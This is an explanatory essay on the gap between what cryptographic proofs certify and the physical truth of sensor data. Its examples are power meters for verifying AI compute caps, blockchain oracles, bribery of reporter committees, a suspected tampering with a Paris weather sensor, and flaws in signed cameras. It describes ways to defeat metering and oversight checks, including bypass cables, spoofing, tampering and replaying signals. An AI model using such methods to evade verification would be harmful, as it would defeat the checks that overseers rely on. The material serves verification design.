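# The trusted-input problem: what proofs can and cannot certify about the physical world

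## What a proof certifies and what it takes on trust

The trusted-input problem is the gap between what a mathematical proof establishes about some data and what is true of the physical things those data describe. Cryptographic proof systems let one party convince another that a calculation is correct, often without revealing the numbers that went into it. Every such system starts from trusted input, which is data that the checker accepts as true of the world without proof. If someone warms a thermometer with their hand, a proof about its readings can be flawless even though the readings give the wrong temperature.

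The problem arises wherever people want software to act on facts about the outside world, whether for electricity billing or for checking that states keep their agreements on AI. It gets harder as the party supplying the data gets better at building instruments or at making them give false readings. The extreme case is a superintelligent prover, one far more capable than the people who check its claims, including at designing and making hardware. It is best to study much more ordinary cases before asking whether any sensor controlled by humans could still prevent such a prover from supplying false data.

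### The vocabulary of proofs

In a proof system, a prover makes a claim and supplies evidence, and a verifier checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim. The claim must be a statement, which here means a sentence about data that a computer could check mechanically, such as "these thousand numbers add up to 52,310". A useful proof system must meet two requirements, which *FORT* (2022), a paper on digital identity, gives in their usual form. Completeness means that a prover with a true statement can convince the verifier. Soundness means that a prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. Many practical systems are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

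A zero-knowledge proof also guarantees the prover that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, gives the formal test, which is whether a simulator could produce a conversation that the verifier cannot distinguish from the real one. If it could, the real conversation revealed nothing more than the truth of the statement.

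These proofs rely largely on two simpler tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. To make a hash commitment to a number, the prover pairs it with a random value and publishes the fingerprint of the pair. The commitment is hiding, since the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the number, and binding, since the prover cannot later open it to a different number. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody without the private key can feasibly sign a new message.

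### A server hall with a 1-megawatt cap

Suppose the operator of a server hall has agreed to draw no more than 1 megawatt. A power meter on the supply cable signs a reading every minute. The load pattern might show what the hall is computing and when, so the operator sends the verifier a proof about the readings instead of the readings themselves.

One could plausibly want a cap like this. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "power accounting", in which inspectors compare a data centre's actual power draw with the draw they would expect from its declared chips, to catch undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that one megawatt supports roughly 1,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent in other chips. The chip alone takes 700 of the roughly 1,000 watts this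 allows for each H100, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, and the rest goes to the equipment around it. A hall of that size is hard to judge from outside, so checking the cap depends heavily on the meter. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a hall uses the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and that one satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

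Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, designed an electricity billing protocol that lets households pay time-of-use tariffs without telling the utility when they cook or sleep. The meter signs commitments to its readings, and the customer computes the bill at home and proves in zero knowledge that it is right. Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum (2010), in *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*, proposed a similar protocol with Pedersen commitments, which use algebra instead of a hash and let one add committed numbers without opening them.

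A 30-day month has n = 43,200 minutes. In minute i the server hall's meter measures vᵢ kilowatts, picks a random number rᵢ and computes the commitment Cᵢ = g^vᵢ · h^rᵢ, where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group and nobody knows how to write h as a power of g. The meter signs Cᵢ together with the minute's number and gives the operator vᵢ, rᵢ and the signature. At the end of the month the operator sends the verifier all the signed commitments and two totals, S = v₁ + … + vₙ and R = r₁ + … + rₙ. The verifier checks the signatures, multiplies all the commitments together and checks that the product equals g^S · h^R, as it must if the totals are correct, because multiplying powers adds their exponents. It then checks that S/n is at most 1,000. The verifier learns the month's average and nothing about any single minute. An operator who wants to hide even the average can replace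 S with a range proof, which is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies within given limits.

Here is what the verifier now has, beside what it wanted:

| | |
|---|---|
| Statement proved | The committed, signed readings average at most 1 megawatt. |
| Fact wanted | The hall draws at most 1 megawatt. |

Part of the difference between the statement and the agreement comes from how the statement is drafted. A hall that runs at 1.6 megawatts for half of each day and 0.4 for the other half satisfies the statement but breaks the agreement. The operator can close that gap with a longer proof showing that every reading stays under 1,000 kilowatts, although each reading may still smooth over changes within its minute. But however the statement is redrafted, it will be about signed numbers and not the hall itself.

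The billing papers state openly what they take on trust. Jawurek and colleagues prove soundness on the assumption that nobody can forge the commitments, because a security chip in the meter signs them. Rial and Danezis guarantee the correct fee for the consumption data that the meter outputs, but rely on a tamper-evident meter to make those data trustworthy. The first assumption listed in *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering* is that the meter resists tampering and that all parties trust it.

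### Six links between the cable and the verdict

Six links connect the electricity to the verifier's decision, and if any one of them fails, the verifier can believe something false even though the proof is valid.

1. Quantity. The meter measures the current in one cable, while the agreement concerns a building. A second cable that bypasses the meter defeats the whole arrangement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, mention hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators as reasons why inspectors might have to look inside a data centre that already has meters.
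2. Sensor. A coil or similar element turns the current into a small voltage. A strong magnet against the casing can upset some coils so that they under-report. This is spoofing, since the attacker leaves the meter alone and changes what reaches it.
3. Number. A converter and some firmware turn the voltage into kilowatts, using a calibration constant. A technician who sets the constant to 0.6 of its proper value makes 1.5 megawatts read as 0.9. That is tampering.
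4. Signature. Someone who copies the private key out of the meter can sign invented readings on a laptop.
5. Transport. The operator carries the readings to the verifier and might lose the ones from the busiest nights. Rial and Danezis have the meter number its outputs in sequence, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap.
6. Proof. The equations that encode the statement may have a hole in them. Ootani (2026), in *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs*, describes a prototype that was meant to prove that a user stood within some radius of a point. The program worked out the yes-or-no answer outside the equations that the verifier checks, so a dishonest prover could set it to "yes" at any distance. With the same bug, the server hall's proof would certify any total at all.

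Cryptographers can do a lot to secure transport and proof, and something to secure the signature, as long as the key stays safe. Their tools stop working towards the top of the list. The bypass cable is difficult to deal with because it leaves the other five links intact: the sensor is accurate, the firmware is genuine, the key is safe, no reading is missing and the equations are right.

### Origin, integrity and truth

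We can ask three separate questions about a reading: which device it came from (origin), whether anyone has changed it since (integrity), and whether it matches the hall's actual draw (truth). If only the meter holds the key, a valid signature establishes the reading's origin and integrity, which together make up its provenance. It does not show whether the reading is true.

A reading can have either sound provenance or truth without the other. With a bypass cable in place, a reading of 0.9 megawatts has sound provenance but misstates the hall's power draw. If the operator scribbles "0.9" on a scrap of paper, the figure may be true even though it has essentially no provenance.

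Ootani's location proofs show the same split in a working system. Anyone with cheap equipment can feed a phone false GPS coordinates, and the phone will then produce a cryptographically valid proof of being somewhere it is not. Ootani writes that such a proof "covers private geometry, not sensor truth". The system's defences against other attacks, such as reusing an old proof or moving it from one application to another, do not prevent this, because the proof is fresh and meant for the application that receives it. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem for shared ledgers in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. A sensor may malfunction or a person may enter something false, and there may be no way to tell whether the record reflects real events. They add that the problem affects digital systems in general, though its best-known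 name, the oracle problem, comes from blockchains, where oracles are services that bring outside facts onto a chain.

### Two halls that look the same

There is a simple argument that no protocol can get around this problem if the verifier receives only messages, even with more rounds of questions or surprise challenges.

Picture two halls. The compliant hall draws 0.9 megawatts, all of it through the meter. The cheating hall draws 1.4 megawatts, 0.9 through the meter and 0.5 through a bypass cable. The verifier sits in another city at the end of a data line. Suppose that, whatever the verifier asks, the cheating hall's operator can send the answer that the compliant hall would have sent, at the moment the compliant hall would have sent it. With a bypass cable this takes no skill, because the meter honestly signs 0.9 in both cases. Then:

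1. What the verifier does at any moment depends on its procedure, on the random numbers it has drawn, and on what has reached it so far and when. Hold the procedure and the random numbers fixed.
2. Before any message has arrived, the verifier is in the same position in both cases, so it asks the same opening question.
3. By supposition the same answer comes back at the same time. The verifier is again in the same position, and asks the same next question.
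4. This repeats until the protocol ends, so the verdict is the same for both halls.
5. The reasoning holds for every possible draw of random numbers, so the verifier accepts both halls with the same probability. If it passes the compliant hall 99 times in 100, it passes the cheating hall 99 times in 100.

Completeness and soundness, read as requirements about the hall, contradict each other here, and no protocol can have both.

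The argument is a standard tool in distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate by exchanging messages. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) uses the same induction, step by step through time, for participants in a blockchain. According to *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a retrospective on the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, researchers in the field have proved hundreds of impossibility results, many by chaining together situations that some participant cannot tell apart. *Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (2019) uses the idea to define knowledge: a participant knows a fact only if the fact holds in every run that looks the same to it. By that standard, the verifier knows that the signed readings keep to the cap, assuming that the cryptography holds, but does not know that the hall does.

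Real messages carry noise, so the two halls may look similar but not identical. Let δ be the largest difference between the halls in the probability of any event the verifier might observe. Their chances of acceptance then differ by at most δ, so the rate of wrongly rejecting compliant halls and the rate of wrongly accepting cheating ones add up to at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, a protocol that passes 99% of compliant halls also passes at least 94% of cheating ones.

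None of the five steps depends on computing power, because a verifier with unlimited computers would still have only the same messages to analyze. The prover's abilities matter earlier, in determining which false situations can pass for true ones. An operator with no bypass cable and no way to forge signatures cannot make a 1.4-megawatt hall look compliant. If the operator can extract the meter's key, one more kind of cheating hall becomes indistinguishable from an honest one. The classical impossibility result for position verification, in which several cooperating cheats pretend to be one person at a claimed place, is an instance of the same argument.

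More proofs do not help either. The messages are equally probable whether the hall is compliant or has a bypass, so they do not change the odds between the two. A verifier who began the year thinking a bypass cable one-fiftieth as likely as a compliant hall should still think so after twelve valid proofs. The proofs do rule out a hall that pulls 1.4 megawatts through an intact meter. One-fiftieth may be too high a starting figure if digging a trench for the cable is expensive and the penalty for discovery is severe, but the protocol provides no evidence about either.

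### What could break the tie

The argument holds only if the cheating hall can send everything that the compliant hall would send. It fails once the verifier has a physical observation whose result the prover cannot reproduce when the claim is false.

Heat is a natural thing to check, because almost all the electricity a server draws leaves the building as heat. The cheating hall therefore has to shed 1.4 megawatts where the compliant one sheds 0.9. Baker and colleagues suggest checking measured power against the cooling equipment, the electrical infrastructure and the heat coming off the site. To pass that check, an operator would have to hide half a megawatt of heat as well as a cable, perhaps by piping hot water into a river. Hiding the heat is probably harder, but it is still possible, and the verifier's heat camera introduces its own quantity, sensor and number, any of which can go wrong.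 Each extra observation rules out some cheating halls that would otherwise pass as honest, but it may not rule out all of them.

Physical checks also depend on surprise. In later work, Rial notes that billing schemes without tamper-resistant meters compensate with measures such as random spot checks, as in some designs for electronic road tolls. A camera records a car at a place the driver could not foresee, and the driver's own log must include that place. An inspector with a current clamp could do the same for the server hall. With a day's warning, though, the operator could have the bypass switched off, and the hall would be compliant during the visit.

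In *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation*, Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues (2015) tried to prove physical claims over a data line, with no secret keys or tamper-resistant hardware on the prover's side. In their temperature scheme, the verifier first makes a chip that can be sent a vast number of challenges. Tiny manufacturing irregularities make its answers unpredictable, and the answers also change unpredictably with temperature. The verifier privately records the chip's answers to a list of challenges at each temperature, then hands the chip over. Later it sends some of those challenges, using each only once, and accepts the prover's claim that the chip is at, say, 40 degrees only if the answers match those recorded at 40 degrees. The team built the circuit on a programmable chip and tested it with a million challenges, but on only one specimen.

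The scheme establishes only the temperature of the chip. The prover could keep the chip in a refrigerator in a hot room, so conclusions about the room need further assumptions about how the prover's premises are arranged. Rührmair and colleagues think the approach might extend to current or voltage if someone can find suitable objects. Such an object would deal with several of the failures listed above, including the stolen key, since it contains no key to steal. In the server hall, it would let the prover prove how much current flows through the object, but the bypass cable would run past it just as it runs past the meter.

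## Blockchain oracles and the difference between origin and truth

A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies kept by many computers, called nodes. Some blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Suppose the operator of the server hall locks $5 million in a smart contract as a bond. At the end of the year, the contract returns the money if the hall has kept to its 1-megawatt cap, and otherwise pays it to the verifier. The rule is easy to program, but the contract cannot measure how much power the hall drew.

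The difficulty comes from how nodes reach agreement. Every node runs the contract itself, and the copies of the ledger stay identical only if all the nodes get the same result from the same input. If each node looked up the hall's power draw, one might get 0.98 megawatts and another, a second later, 1.01. So nodes can use only data already on the chain, and somebody has to put outside data there. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists stock quotes, sports results and flight delays among the outside facts that contracts need.

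An oracle is a service that delivers facts about the outside world to a blockchain contract. Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, proposed the arrangement in 2011. For example, a contract can release an inheritance when an outside party reports the death. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (Caldarelli and Ornaghi, 2025) defines the oracle problem as an agent's inability to know whether information from an oracle is authentic and unbiased. Those are separate requirements, and designers have made much more progress on authenticity. Allen and colleagues note that an oracle can ensure that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.

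### Proving that a web page is genuine

Suppose the hall's meter cannot sign anything, and its readings appear only on the power company's website, behind the operator's password. The operator could send a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to forge. The operator could also forge a recording of the encrypted web traffic, because of how Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, authenticates messages. At the start of a session, the website proves its identity with a digital signature, and the browser and the site agree on a secret key. From then on, instead of signing its messages, the site attaches to each one a short tag computed with the shared key, and the browser checks the tag. Since the browser holds the same key, the operator can compute a valid tag for any message they invent.

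Every design for exporting web data therefore has to keep the complete key away from the person making the claim. Town Crier, the first oracle to rely on protected hardware, keeps the key inside a region of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. It works like this:

1. The operator sends a program inside the protected region the website's address, the question to answer ("was every reading at most 1,000 kilowatts?") and an encrypted password.
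2. The program logs in over TLS and downloads the page.
3. It computes the answer and outputs it with an attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which program produced the result.

Anyone who checks the attestation learns, without seeing the password or the individual readings, that a known program fetched the page from the power company's site and computed the answer from it. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine, because attackers have broken protected hardware before.

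*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for the special hardware by splitting the key. It uses two-party computation, which lets two people calculate something from their combined secrets without showing those secrets to each other.

1. The operator and the verifier act together as the browser. They run the opening of the TLS session jointly, so that each ends up with only part of the key. The website sees an ordinary visitor.
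2. With the verifier's help, the operator sends the request and receives the encrypted reply.
3. The operator commits to that reply while still lacking the verifier's part of the key. At this point the operator could not have computed a valid tag for an invented page.
4. The verifier hands over its part. The operator can now check the page, and proves in zero knowledge that it satisfies the statement.

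Over a long-distance connection, the joint opening took 2.85 seconds, the request 2.52 seconds, and the proofs between 3 and 13 seconds, depending on the application. Zhang and colleagues also addressed quotation out of context. If the company's page lists the server hall at 1.4 megawatts and the operator's car park at 0.1, the operator could reveal only the "0.1". DECO therefore requires the prover to show where a fragment sits in the page's structure, as well as that it appears.

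The verifier can avoid the slow joint opening by relaying the traffic between the operator and the website and keeping a copy of the encrypted messages. However, an attacker who can reroute internet traffic between the verifier and the site may be able to defeat this method, so Allen and colleagues recommend the two-party version when the stakes are high. Companies now sell all these designs as "zkTLS", including the hardware-based ones, which use no zero-knowledge proofs.

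DECO is secure only if the verifier and the operator do not collude, because together they hold the whole key and can forge whatever they like. A smart contract cannot take part in a two-party computation, so an oracle node has to act as the verifier, and everyone relying on the contract has to trust that node. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by querying several nodes and requiring a majority to agree.

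DECO also assumes an honest server, and its security definition treats the website's reply as the ground truth. For the server hall, a perfect DECO proof would establish only what the power company's website displayed. If the operator has run a bypass cable around the meter, the website still displays the metered 0.9 megawatts, and the proof verifies even though the hall draws more power.

The person making the claim can also influence genuine data in subtler ways. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, built a system in which a language model inside protected hardware reads someone's authenticated records and certifies a claim about that person, for instance that a long history of buying espresso equipment indicates expertise in home espresso. Someone without the expertise could try to get the certificate by buying the equipment. Breckenridge and colleagues tested an attack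 of this sort on real Amazon transaction data and found that authentication made the attack cost money, because the purchases have to be real, but that a modest budget still shifted the score noticeably.

### Committees of reporters

The other common design uses several reporters instead of one. Each looks up the value independently, ideally from a different source, and submits it to the contract. The contract uses the median, or middle value, of the reports. Reporters usually also lock up a deposit, which they lose if their report turns out to be false or is too far from the median.

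The median is better than the average because a few false reports cannot move it far. Suppose seven reporters measure a hall that draws 1.4 megawatts. Four report 1.4, and three bribed by the operator report zero. The average is 0.8, which would pass the cap, but the median is still 1.4. As long as more than half the reports are honest, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest report. If the reporters must also reach agreement among themselves over an unreliable network, the design often requires that fewer than a third of them be dishonest.

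A committee proves nothing in the cryptographic sense. It makes a false value unlikely, provided that the reporters' errors are independent. Say that each of seven reporters is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least four are wrong is

C(7,4)·0.1⁴·0.9³ + C(7,5)·0.1⁵·0.9² + C(7,6)·0.1⁶·0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

or about 0.27 per cent, where C(7,k) counts the ways of choosing k reporters out of seven. This is an upper limit on the chance of a wrong median, since reports that err in opposite directions partly cancel out.

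If all seven reporters read the same thermometer, and it has been rigged with probability 0.1, the median is wrong 10 per cent of the time even if every reporter is careful and honest. That is about 37 times as often as with seven independent reporters. With 21 independent reporters the chance of a wrong majority falls to roughly 1.4 in a million, but with 21 reporters reading one thermometer it is still 10 per cent. Adding thermometers does reduce the risk. If seven careful reporters use three thermometers, with three reading one and two reading each of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two thermometers are rigged. If each is rigged independently with probability 0.1, that happens 2.8 per cent of the time. This is still about ten times the figure for seven independent reporters, so anyone assessing a committee should check how many instruments it uses before counting its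 members.

Caldarelli and Ornaghi list other ways independence can fail: one person may run many of the reporters under different names, reporters may copy each other's figures instead of checking, or they may settle on a standard answer that nobody verifies. Making reporters commit to their figures before revealing them prevents copying from the ledger, but they can still share figures by telephone.

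Committees are also better suited to events that many people can observe. Caldarelli and Ornaghi draw on a classification that calls these events "discernible" and calls events that only a specific source can report "recondite". An election result is discernible, so a liar on the committee has to contradict what everybody else can see. The current in a cable inside a private building is recondite. Seven reporters could all read the hall's meter, or the power company's website, but their reports would all depend on the same instrument.

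### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Something very close to the rigged thermometer seems to have happened in April 2026. Polymarket, an American platform for betting on future events, offered daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. It settled them using the official station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On 6 April at about 7 p.m., the reading jumped to 22 °C after averaging 18 °C that afternoon. One user won $14,000 by betting on 22 °C, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). Nine days later the reading jumped again. Station data described in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* show the temperature peaking at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, starting to fall, and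 then rising from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped abruptly. An anonymous trader who had staked $119 on the temperature going higher than the market expected made a profit of $21,398 (Deseret News, 2026). Together, the two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature contract that month.

Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint for tampering with the airport police. Members of a French weather association speculated that somebody had pointed a battery-powered hairdryer at the sensor. That would be spoofing, while altering the station's electronics would be tampering. Nobody has publicly established that either happened. The cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according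 to Clubic's *Polymarket bloqué en France* (2026), and in July Open's *Stangata su Polymarket, anche la Francia blocca la piattaforma di scommesse* (2026) still described deliberate interference as a strong suspicion. The anomaly is well documented and a person probably caused it, but that has not been confirmed.

The case is still a good test of the oracle designs, because none of them would have made any difference. If somebody did heat the sensor, a Town Crier attestation or a DECO proof would have correctly shown that 21.9 °C was the figure on the weather service's website, and a committee of a hundred honest reporters would have agreed on it.

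People caught the anomaly because the humidity fell at the same moment and the sudden warmth came in the evening, when the air was already cooling. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather intelligence firm, told The Straits Times that he spotted the problem quickly because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out on readings from the same station. Someone with an independent financial interest in accurate readings happened to be watching. In response, Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, from 19 April. This probably makes a repeat less likely for a while, but the new contracts still depend on one station.

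### Whether deposits are enough

Defenders of oracle networks often reply that certainty is unnecessary as long as lying costs more than it earns. This is a reasonable standard. Banks do not prove that their vaults are impenetrable, and most people who could steal from their employers decide it isn't worth it. Economic incentives probably work well for facts that many people can observe, when the sums at stake are modest and the deposits are large.

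If seven reporters, each with a $10,000 deposit, had settled the Paris bet, a cheat would have had to bribe four of them to corrupt the median. If each demanded at least the deposit they stood to lose, the bribes would have cost at least $40,000, more than the $21,398 profit. The cheat could still have profited by using a hairdryer on the instrument, and no reporter would have lied or forfeited a deposit. An attacker chooses the cheapest point in the chain from the physical quantity to the payout, so deposits protect a contract only up to the cost of interfering with the instrument.

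The $40,000 is also too optimistic. It assumes that the network can tell who lied. If the rule is that reporters lose their deposit when they stray from the median, then a successful conspiracy of four takes the deposits of the three honest reporters. A clever briber can exploit this at almost no cost, in a scheme known as the P + epsilon attack. Say that each reporter earns a $100 fee for matching the median and loses $10,000 for missing it. The briber publicly promises $10,200 to anyone who reports the false value and ends up in the minority. Here is what one reporter then gains or loses:

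| | Most others report the truth | Most others report the false value |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the truth | +$100 | −$10,000 |
| Reports the false value | −$10,000 + $10,200 = +$200 | +$100 |

Lying pays better in both columns, and if the other six split evenly, the reporter earns $100 either way. If everyone reasons like this, the false value wins and the briber pays nothing, because nobody who lied is in the minority. The briber only needs to make the promise credible, perhaps by locking the money in their own smart contract. At most three of the seven can lie and still be in the minority, so $30,600 is enough to cover the promise.

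Reporters might refuse on principle, or because they expect years of fees that a scandal would end. Some networks also let anyone challenge a report and send the dispute to a larger group. These defences are real, but they rely on people who care about the truth, or can check it, independently of the payment rule. A network can punish a lie by taking the reporter's deposit only after someone has identified the lie.

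Another problem is that the network records how much its reporters have deposited, but not how much money depends on their answer. Anyone can write a new contract that uses the same feed, or bet on it privately, so the profit from corrupting the feed can grow without the deposits growing to match.

The server hall's $5 million bond has a simpler version of this problem. The expected penalty for cheating is the bond multiplied by the chance of detection. If the verifier has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a bypass cable, the operator faces an expected loss of $50,000, and will cheat if half a megawatt of undeclared computing is worth more than that. Raising either the bond to $50 million or the chance of detection to 10 per cent would multiply the expected loss by ten. If the chance of detection is practically zero, no bond is large enough to deter cheating. A state that thinks its security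 depends on the hidden computing may not respond to fines at all.

### Why the answers need a signature

Computer scientists also use "oracle" in an older, more general sense, dating to Alan Turing in 1939, for any outside source that a computation can consult and whose answers it cannot work out for itself. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2 October 2026), Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız use it for sources such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory test. They ask whether someone can check a result that depends on such a source without learning the confidential data behind it. Suppose an AI system has designed a drug molecule and its owner claims that the molecule passes a set of tests. The owner and a prospective partner can both use the laboratory, but the partner wants to verify the claim and the owner wants to keep the structure secret.

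They prove that no method works for all such computations, even if the verifier may take far longer than the original computation took. The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones, with m columns and 2ᵐ rows. In the drug example, each row is a possible molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means that the molecule passed. The prover claims that some row is all zeros and wants to keep secret which one. Anybody who knows the row can check it by reading m entries, but finding it by searching is impractical when m is large, since each row is all zeros with probability only 2⁻ᵐ. For large m, a random table has no such row about 37 per cent of the time.

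1. Take a table with no all-zero row, so that the claim is false. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends that its entries are all zeros, and otherwise follows the honest prover's instructions.
2. Compare this with a table in which that one row really is all zeros, so that the claim is true. An honest prover there behaves exactly as the cheat does, and the two tables agree everywhere else.
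3. The verifier must reject the false claim and accept the true one, so it must come across some difference between the two cases. The only difference is in that row.
4. The verifier therefore has to look up an entry in that row, and to do so it has to know which row it is. The protocol has given away the secret.

This argument has the same structure as the one about the two halls, except that here the verifier can consult the source directly but gives up privacy by doing so. The theorem does not rule out private checks for particular computations whose answers are more patterned than a random table.

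Chiesa and colleagues also show that adding a second prover does not help. In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, two provers argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. If both provers know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one does, the opponent and the judge can be treated as a single verifier, to which the impossibility result applies.

Their solution is for the source to sign its answers. When someone submits a question q, the laboratory returns the answer a with a signature on the pair (q, a). The owner of the molecule keeps the record of questions, answers and signatures private and proves in zero knowledge that the record exists, supports the claim, and contains only valid signatures. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation that requires no visit to the laboratory. The owner can prove a false claim only by forging a signature.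 The construction needs no cryptographic assumption beyond secure hash functions.

The electricity billing protocols already work much this way, with the meter as the signer. The theorem suggests why a signer is hard to avoid when the readings have to stay private. But the verifier then has to rely on the signer, which Chiesa and colleagues say "is trusted to sign only genuine answers and to keep its signing key private". The signer may be a doctor, a laboratory or a piece of trusted hardware. It sees every question, and anyone who steals its key can prove anything.

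An honest signer with a safe key may still sign something misleading, because the questions in the theorem are strings of symbols, while those sent to a laboratory are physical samples. The owner could declare one molecule and send a vial of another that is known to pass. The laboratory would then sign a correct result under the wrong molecule's name. To prevent this, it would have to make the compound itself from the declared structure, or identify the vial's contents before testing them.

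## How a physical quantity becomes a signed number

The laboratory in the drug example signs a correct result for whichever vial it receives. A power meter has the same weakness because it signs a reading of whatever magnetic field reaches its sensor. The signature covers only the last step of a process that begins with the field around a cable, and most ways of falsifying a reading act on earlier steps.

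### From the cable to the signature

Take one minute in which the server hall draws exactly 1 megawatt from an ordinary 400-volt, three-phase supply.

1. Field. Each of the three conductors carries about 1,440 amperes of alternating current, which surrounds the conductor with an alternating magnetic field.
2. Transducer. A transducer turns one physical quantity into another, usually an electrical one. Here it is a current transformer, an iron ring around the conductor with 2,000 turns of fine wire wound on it. The field drives about 0.72 amperes through the wire, which is 1/2,000 of the current in the conductor.
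3. Analogue signal. The small current passes through a 1-ohm resistor and produces 0.72 volts. Two thin wires carry this voltage to the meter's circuit board.
4. Digitisation. A converter samples the signal 4,000 times a second and rounds each sample to one of 65,536 levels. A second converter does the same for the supply voltage. The firmware multiplies each current sample by the voltage sample from the same instant, averages the 240,000 products for the minute, applies a calibration constant and adds up the three conductors. The result is 1,000 kilowatts.
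5. Signature. The meter commits to that number and signs the commitment together with the minute's number, as in the billing protocol.

Digitisation adds almost no error. If the converter spans 3 volts, one level is about 0.00005 volts. But each step preserves only the size and shape of its input, not its cause. The transformer's output depends on the net current through the ring. If a second conductor through the same ring carries 500 amperes in the opposite direction, the fine wire carries exactly the current it would carry in a hall drawing 500 amperes less. As in the argument about the two halls, no later step can recover the difference, however good the converter or secure the key.

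### Five ways to get a false reading

It helps to separate five failures that make a sensor's data wrong, because a signature affects each one differently. People often call all of them "spoofing."

| Failure | Example in the server hall | What a signature does |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The operator runs the second conductor through the ring. | Nothing. The meter signs the low reading. |
| Tampering | A technician changes the calibration constant. | Nothing by itself. |
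| Substitution | Another device sends readings in the meter's place. | It exposes a device without a registered key, but not one with a copied key. |
| Relocation | The operator moves the genuine meter to a smaller hall. | Nothing. It identifies the meter, not the cable. |
| Replay | The operator sends last Sunday's readings again. | It exposes the replay if each message must contain a fresh challenge. |

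A signature also exposes any change to a reading on its way to the verifier. Remote attestation, a signed report of the software a device is running, can catch some tampering.

In a fresh challenge, the verifier sends the meter a random number that nobody could have predicted, and the meter includes it in the next message it signs. An old message contains an old number, so the verifier rejects it. Numbering the messages is weaker, because an operator who could set the meter's clock forward might stockpile signed messages for future minutes. But the challenge shows only that the signature is new. If the operator records the voltage from the transformer on a quiet night and plays it into the converter during a busy one, the meter will sign the old measurement together with the new number.

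### Cameras that sign photographs

Signed photographs are a good test case because anyone can buy one of the cameras and attack it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching signed histories to images, video and sound. A camera that follows the standard computes a hash of the photograph, puts the hash in a record with statements about the device, the time and any edits, and signs the record. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers.

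Suppose someone displays a fake picture on a good screen and photographs it with such a camera, keeping the screen's edges out of the frame. The signature is valid and the record is accurate, because this camera did take this photograph, but anyone who thinks it is a photograph of the event itself will be wrong.

The companies involved mostly accept this. Microsoft helped to found the coalition, yet *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), written by its own researchers, says that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". Sony, which sells signing cameras, tells customers that a digital signature alone cannot confirm authenticity. Some of its cameras therefore record depth along with the image, so that a checker can tell whether the subject was three-dimensional. A flat screen should fail that test, but a staged scene with actors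 and props would pass.

Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025). Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image from a camera that lacked the signing feature. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended its signing service. In the following weeks, Horshack used the same mode to make his camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen.

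Horshack inserted his picture as data somewhere between the image sensor and the signature, without fooling the sensor or needing to alter the signing camera. The equivalent for the server hall would be a meter with a service menu that lets the operator type in a reading, which the meter then signs.

The suspension prevented users from installing new certificates (the signed documents that authenticate a camera's key), but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Later in September, Nikon told registered users that it would revoke the certificates already issued and that images signed with them could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Horshack told PetaPixel that Nikon had done all it could, but that the available verification tools checked for revoked certificates only if the user turned that option on.

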